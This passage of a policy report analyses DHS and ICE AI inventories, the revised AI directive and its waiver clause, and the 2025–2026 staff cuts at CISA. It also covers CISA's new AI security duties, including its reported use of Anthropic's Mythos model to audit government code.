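The update also revealed that ICE's translation tool, used in immigration interviews, had been running for about a year, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, praised the new entry for naming the vendor, the risks and the steps to reduce them, but criticized ICE for disclosing the tool's use so late.

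Hurricane Score rated people outside detention from one to five on how likely they were to abscond during their immigration cases. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. The deadline may also have contributed to its retirement, since retiring a tool is one way to comply. ICE's résumé tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score job applicants, lasted about half a year. Like Hurricane Score, it was high-impact and had unfinished safeguards in January.

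In February, Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the January version of the inventory contained the required information. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had not met even the administration's own minimal standards. They could both be right, because the GAO checked whether the information was there, not whether it was enough to judge the tools, and it did so before DHS deleted some of it.

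### The revised directive and its waiver clause

A revised Directive 139-08 took effect in September 2026, and DHS quietly released it the following month. Wilkinson found only minimal changes to the ban on improper large-scale surveillance and improper predictions of people's emotional state or future behaviour.

ICE may soon test that ban. In September it awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract that would allow it to monitor a million people and identify possible crime or fraud before it happens. ICE said it would assess whether any AI used under the contract is consistent with the directive. Even if the directive applies in full, ICE can argue that this monitoring is not "improper".

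DHS removed or edited language about promoting equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability. It also changed the chief privacy officer's job from ensuring that AI "does not erode" privacy protections to ensuring that it "complies" with them. The new duty is narrower, because a tool can follow every existing rule and still reduce people's privacy.

The directive now requires DHS to share its custom-built code, AI models and related data across government, and to release AI code as open-source software, in line with M-25-21. The open-source releases could let outsiders inspect some of the department's tools. Bowman warned that one component could reuse a model that another had reviewed for a different purpose, and that the original privacy and civil rights analysis might not cover the new use.

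The most controversial addition allows the chief AI officer to waive any requirement in the directive, including the bans. Bowman said the officer could grant waivers without independent review, public notice or an expiry date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, called the provision "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through". But a waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy", which rules out more waivers than the critics suggest.

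A waiver cannot authorize unlawful discrimination or unlawful surveillance, and it cannot replace OMB's government-wide rules. OMB still requires agencies to report waivers of the high-impact safeguards and recertify them yearly, so Bowman's complaint about notice and expiry does not hold for those waivers.

The condition also limits what DHS would gain by waiving its ban on using AI as the sole basis for enforcement. If an output is the only basis for an arrest, it is also a principal basis, so the tool is high-impact and OMB's human oversight requirement applies. For face matches, the separate policy that EPIC cited would also apply if it is still in force.

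The critics' case is stronger for uses that only DHS's own rules prohibit. Surveillance or profiling can be lawful but still improper under the directive, and the chief AI officer could apparently now permit it. The clause may matter most for national security systems and the department's intelligence office, where OMB's high-impact rules do not apply. Levinson-Waldman also reasonably argues that a capable official could write a justification for almost any waiver. Someone outside the chief AI officer's control would have to challenge the waiver, and might not know it existed.

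### Who is in charge

The waiver clause gives the chief AI officer much more power, but it is unclear who now has the job. On 26 August, *DHS CIO Antoine McCord to exit agency* (Wilkinson, 2026) cited two sources who said McCord was about to leave. DHS would not comment, and the report named no successor.

Besides being chief information officer and chief AI officer, McCord was acting head of information security and oversaw the department's biometrics office. He was therefore responsible both for expanding biometric technology and for deciding when its safeguards could be waived. He had also worked at Anduril, which made the surveillance towers, though it isn't known whether he had any part in rating them.

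McCord reorganized the chief information officer's office and moved people from headquarters into senior technology posts in the components. DHS said the new structure streamlined operations and improved coordination, but it did not answer later questions about the details. Central control could make it easier to apply one set of AI rules across the department, but it also leaves a larger gap when the person in charge departs. Sources described "tumult" and internal friction.

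Markwayne Mullin, until then a Republican senator from Oklahoma, replaced Noem as secretary in March 2026. His views on AI are hard to establish. DHS issued the July inventory and the revised directive during his tenure. They suggest continuity with Noem's tenure, but they don't show how closely he was involved.

### The "super intelligence" order

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). He also gave the White House science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That made the draft due on 28 November.

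The order covers DHS, which has at least partly adopted the new vocabulary. In October an ICE spokesperson used the term "Super Intelligence" while citing a directive that still had "Artificial Intelligence" in its title. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that other agencies have been slower, and that some were still using "AI" in early December.

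The order does not appear to alter M-25-21. It leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, so DHS still has to classify its tools and apply OMB's safeguards under either name. The new definition could matter more if OMB adopts it. "Superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses the best human minds, and such a definition would exclude a face-matching app or a tool that extracts addresses from warrants.

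## Cuts at CISA and their effect on its AI work, 2025 to 2026

CISA, which leads the department's work on defending infrastructure against attacks that use AI, lost more than a quarter of its employees in 2025. By mid-2026 it had new AI tasks and was reportedly using one of the most capable models available to look for flaws in government software. The staff losses clearly hurt some of its services, but their effect on its AI work is harder to determine.

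### CISA's AI work in January 2025

Guidance was the most visible part of this work. In November 2023 CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for building AI systems securely, and in 2024 CISA helped write advice on deploying them. CISA continued to issue guidance under Trump. In May 2025 it joined the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and foreign partners in publishing guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI. That December CISA and its Australian counterpart led the writing of guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

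Under EO 14110, CISA had analysed AI risks across infrastructure sectors and sorted them into attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or operation of those systems. The order's requirement for yearly sector assessments ended when Trump revoked it. CISA could have continued the work voluntarily, but its National Risk Management Center, which analyses risks to infrastructure, was expecting significant cuts by April 2025, according to *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025).

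Six days before the inauguration, CISA published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information with AI companies about AI security incidents, based partly on two exercises with industry. It is unclear how much companies have used it since.

CISA's first chief AI officer, Lisa Einstein, took the job in August 2024 and reportedly left in early 2025. It is unclear whether the agency has replaced her.

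### How many people left

In April 2025, Temple-Raston and Smalley reported a plan to remove about 1,300 people from CISA. Their source said the agency would cut around half of its full-time staff and another 40 percent of its contractors. Those figures are hard to reconcile, since half of an agency of about 3,300 would be about 1,650. Officials were still deciding who would go. Cuts were also likely at the division that coordinates with industry and on the team that hunts for intruders in networks.

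By June 2025, about 1,000 employees had left through buyouts, early retirements and layoffs, more than 600 of them in the second round of departures. Geller (2025) reported in *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far* that one employee put the remaining staff at around 2,200. The total of 1,000 excluded contractors, many of whom had also stopped working for CISA after it abruptly cancelled their contracts. Fourteen senior leaders resigned, including the heads of several operational and regional divisions, according to Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025).

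Later counts show a slightly smaller loss. MeriTalk gives about 3,300 employees in January 2025 and 2,389 in December, a fall of 28 percent. But Nick Andersen, the acting director, told Congress in March 2026 that staffing had dropped further during that year's DHS shutdown, though he gave no new figure. The usual description, "nearly a third", may well be right after that drop.

### What the White House requested and what Congress cut

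The White House first proposed cutting $495 million from CISA's budget and almost a third of its jobs. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reported that Congress reduced the budget cut to around $300 million. But by June 2025, CISA had already lost about as many staff as the White House wanted to cut.

For fiscal year 2027, the White House requested about $2.49 billion for CISA, $386 million less than the agency received in 2025. It also proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026), which puts the proposed budget cut at more than $700 million. The two estimates of the cut probably use different baselines, and CISA has not already lost either amount.

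At a Senate hearing in November 2026, Democratic senator Elissa Slotkin spoke of a $385 million cut to CISA under Trump (Gooding, 2026, *Trump's pick for internet security chief questioned over "cyber 9/11" fears*). That is almost exactly the difference between the agency's 2025 funding and the 2027 request, so Slotkin may have described a proposed cut as one already made.

At the time of that hearing, a stopgap law was funding the government until 11 December and Congress had not settled the 2027 budget, so CISA did not yet know whether it would grow or shrink.

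### The arguments over the cuts

The administration wants CISA to return to two core duties, defending federal networks and coordinating with infrastructure operators. It says it can save money by merging redundant security advisers and programmes. It also accuses the agency of having been "a hub in the Censorship Industrial Complex", according to ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'*.

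That accusation refers to CISA's past work on election misinformation. Trump dismissed its first director, Chris Krebs, in 2020 after Krebs publicly rejected claims that the election had been stolen. In April 2025 Trump revoked Krebs's security clearances and ordered a review of everything CISA had done in the previous six years. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee overseeing DHS, has said he wants to abolish the agency over what he calls its censorship of conservative views.

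This complaint might justify ending the misinformation work, but it has little to do with losing specialists who test defences by simulating attacks. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the layoffs included members of these "red teams". Security Management's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* cites reporting in which observers from across the political spectrum described CISA in February 2026 as significantly diminished, even on its core missions.

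The claim about duplication is more plausible, because a large agency can easily end up with overlapping programmes. But the administration would need to show which ones overlapped. Many people also left through general buyout offers, which are a poor way to remove duplication because the people who accept them are not necessarily those doing redundant work.

On 20 August 2026 five House Democrats, including Bennie Thompson and James Walkinshaw, led a request for the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to study how the staffing and programme cuts had affected CISA's ability to do its job (Office of Rep. Walkinshaw, 2026). They wrote that little was known about the effects or about how CISA had replaced the lost expertise. They also pointed out that the 2027 budget request conflicted with Secretary Mullin's stated plan to rebuild the agency within a year.

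Greig reports that the GAO confirmed receiving the request and was still deciding whether to take it up. The letter also relays complaints that industry leaders and local officials made to a senator about slower and weaker support from CISA. The complaints are useful testimony but don't show how widespread the problem was.

### New AI duties

Meanwhile the administration gave DHS more to do on AI security. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, told the department to:

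- set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, where infrastructure sectors would exchange intelligence on threats to AI security;
- issue and maintain guidance for companies on AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats;
- update CISA's playbooks for responding to cyber incidents so that they cover AI systems.

The December 2025 guidance on operational technology fits the second task. The centre was the most ambitious proposal, and it is unclear whether DHS has opened it. Similar centres in several industries collect reports from their members, analyse them and circulate warnings, so they are useful only if companies trust them with embarrassing information.

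By mid-June 2026 Trump had also signed an executive order on vetting the most advanced AI models. Under the order, developers can voluntarily give the government up to a month to examine a model's national security risks before its public release, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Bhakta reports that CISA's part is to build a classified system for evaluating which models are powerful enough to warrant government scrutiny. CISA will need people who understand frontier AI for this work, which is quite different from advising a power company on passwords and backups.

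### CISA and Mythos

Anthropic's AI model Mythos is very good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". A US official later made a milder claim, confirming to the Associated Press that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified systems.

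CISA had already tested AI for this purpose in a pilot required by EO 14110. CISA finished the pilot in 2024 and concluded that AI tools could supplement existing methods but not replace them. Models improved greatly over the next two years, so that result is weak evidence of what CISA could do with Mythos.

The White House was slow to decide what CISA should do with the model. Kelley (2026) reported in *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* that on 11 June officials were still discussing whether the agency should use it to scan other agencies' networks. At about that time, CISA got full access to Mythos Preview, an early version of the model, but without clear instructions from the White House, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*.

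By early July CISA was using Mythos to search government code for flaws that spies or criminals could exploit, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Reuters (recounted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*). Almost nothing about the work is on the record, not even how many flaws CISA has found or how many of them agencies have fixed.

The administration's wider policy on these models was erratic. In June it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers in response. The government had flagged a potential security issue, but Anthropic said the issue did not warrant such an order. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the government to lift the order, arguing that it took good defensive tools away from Americans while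 adversaries advanced.

Better models could make up for some of CISA's missing staff, since a model can read far more code than a team of analysts. But they also create work, because people have to confirm each flaw a model finds, decide which flaws matter most, and persuade the agency that owns the software to fix them. If CISA lacks the staff for that, finding more flaws may mostly add to the backlog.

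### Fewer assessments and some new staff

In late August 2026 CISA stopped offering six free assessments that its regional staff had carried out for infrastructure operators. They included reviews of an operator's general resilience, ransomware readiness, incident handling and reliance on outside organisations, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *CISA Scraps 6 Free Cybersecurity Assessments for Critical Infrastructure Operators*.

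CISA said it dropped six free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators to reduce redundancy, and that it would direct operators to its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a set of recommended security measures. Some of the six do sound alike, such as the Cyber Resilience Reviews and the Cyber Resilience Essentials surveys. But *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reports that concerns about workload prompted the decision. Tatyana Bolton, who heads an industry group for operational technology security, blamed "severe budget cuts".

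The published goals do not fully replace the assessments. An operator with a capable security team can work through the goals alone, but a small utility may need someone to visit and explain what is wrong. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis told McKay that many water utilities have about 12 employees, one of whom does cybersecurity in his spare time. In the Lawfare article *CISA, Market Failures, and the End of Free Cyber Assessments*, Healey (2026) argues that the government must replace the assessments with something better.

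CISA had begun hiring again by then. It had started making offers for 329 posts it considered critical to its mission, but it was unclear in late August how many people had arrived, according to Alger in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources*. In September the agency was preparing to bring in roughly 250 employees, according to Geller (2026) in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*.

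The planned hires would replace about a quarter of the people who left. New employees cannot immediately replace the experience and contacts of the old ones. The 2027 request would also eliminate more than three times as many positions as CISA was about to fill. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, called the administration's approach "deeply confused". It seems hard to defend hiring for critical posts while asking Congress to shrink the agency again, unless the cuts would fall on quite different work.

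In October CISA published a new strategic plan, in which it promised deeper partnerships and more proactive defence (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). CISA also set a yearlong schedule in the plan for reviewing its capabilities and reporting on progress (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). Such a review would have been more useful before the buyouts, when CISA could have used it to decide which people to keep.

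### A new forum for industry

The notice that ended the AI Safety and Security Board in March 2025 also abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). For nearly two decades, government and industry had used CIPAC to discuss threats in private, because it was exempt from the rules that open federal advisory meetings to the public. Without it, some sectors shared less information with the government. The oil and gas industry, for example, stopped sharing its cyber working group's findings, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' analysis *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026).

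DHS unveiled a replacement, ANCHOR-CI, on 1 July 2026, more than 15 months later. It allows for councils that cover a single sector, several sectors, an industry that spans sectors, or a region. CISA manages the councils and its director has the final say over who joins, whereas industries chose their own representatives under CIPAC. This could let CISA bring people together faster in an emergency. It could also make companies wary if they suspect political favouritism, so FDD sensibly recommends that CISA publish its criteria for choosing members.

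FDD says ANCHOR-CI restores the old legal protections, but Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks CIPAC's liability protections, which let companies share information without worrying about regulators. The two may be referring to different protections, since FDD describes the protections mainly as exemptions from open-meeting rules. If so, a company could speak privately and still worry that a regulator would use what it said.

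That matters for AI because companies may be reluctant to admit that someone has tampered with their models or that an AI system has caused a failure. ANCHOR-CI could host an AI council covering several sectors, which would partly replace the AI board.

### How much did AI work suffer?

The known damage to CISA's AI work is fairly limited. The sector risk assessments lost their mandate because Trump revoked EO 14110, not because CISA ran short of staff. Einstein's departure could have been ordinary turnover at a change of administration. The agency kept publishing AI guidance, and it gained access to Mythos after most of the departures.

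The cuts probably slowed some of CISA's AI work. The agency lost senior leaders and technical specialists just as AI security was becoming more important, and at least some of them had probably contributed to that work. But there is no good public data on how many people worked on AI before and after the cuts, or on which projects CISA delayed or dropped.

The stronger concern is defence against attackers who use AI, which depends on CISA's ordinary services as much as on its AI specialists. In August 2026 federal agencies warned of an "active threat" to infrastructure from attackers using AI-generated exploit scripts, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The best protection is often routine work such as fixing known flaws, keeping backups and practising for emergencies, and the discontinued assessments helped operators with this. No one has shown that a particular AI-assisted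 attack succeeded because CISA withdrew its help, but small operators are now more likely to face such attacks without it.

### Acting directors and a disputed nominee

CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Jen Easterly left at the end of the Biden administration. Madhu Gottumukkala, one of the acting directors, lost the post in February 2026 after a series of scandals, including one over his use of ChatGPT. Andersen replaced him. Trump's first nominee, Sean Plankey, withdrew in 2026 after months without a confirmation vote.

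In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio to lead CISA. LoSapio is the chief information security officer of Palantir, which makes ICE's ELITE tool. At his hearing on 19 November, he promised to identify the gaps in CISA and report back to the committee (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). He also wanted to give defenders the tools they need, including AI.

LoSapio declined to judge the staff cuts from outside the agency and did not "necessarily believe more money means more security", but offered to request more resources if analysis showed a need. That position is defensible for a newcomer, but it gave senators no indication of what LoSapio would restore first.

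LoSapio drew more opposition by declining to say who won the 2020 election and denying that the Capitol was attacked on 6 January 2021. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, called the nominee "disqualified". Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, then planned to place holds on the nomination (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump's CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks*). A hold forces Senate leaders to use scarce time on a vote, but does not block a nominee outright.

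The committee did not vote at the hearing, and Matishak expected a vote after the Thanksgiving break. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027. If senators do not confirm LoSapio before then, Trump will probably have to resubmit the nomination to a less friendly Senate or choose someone else.
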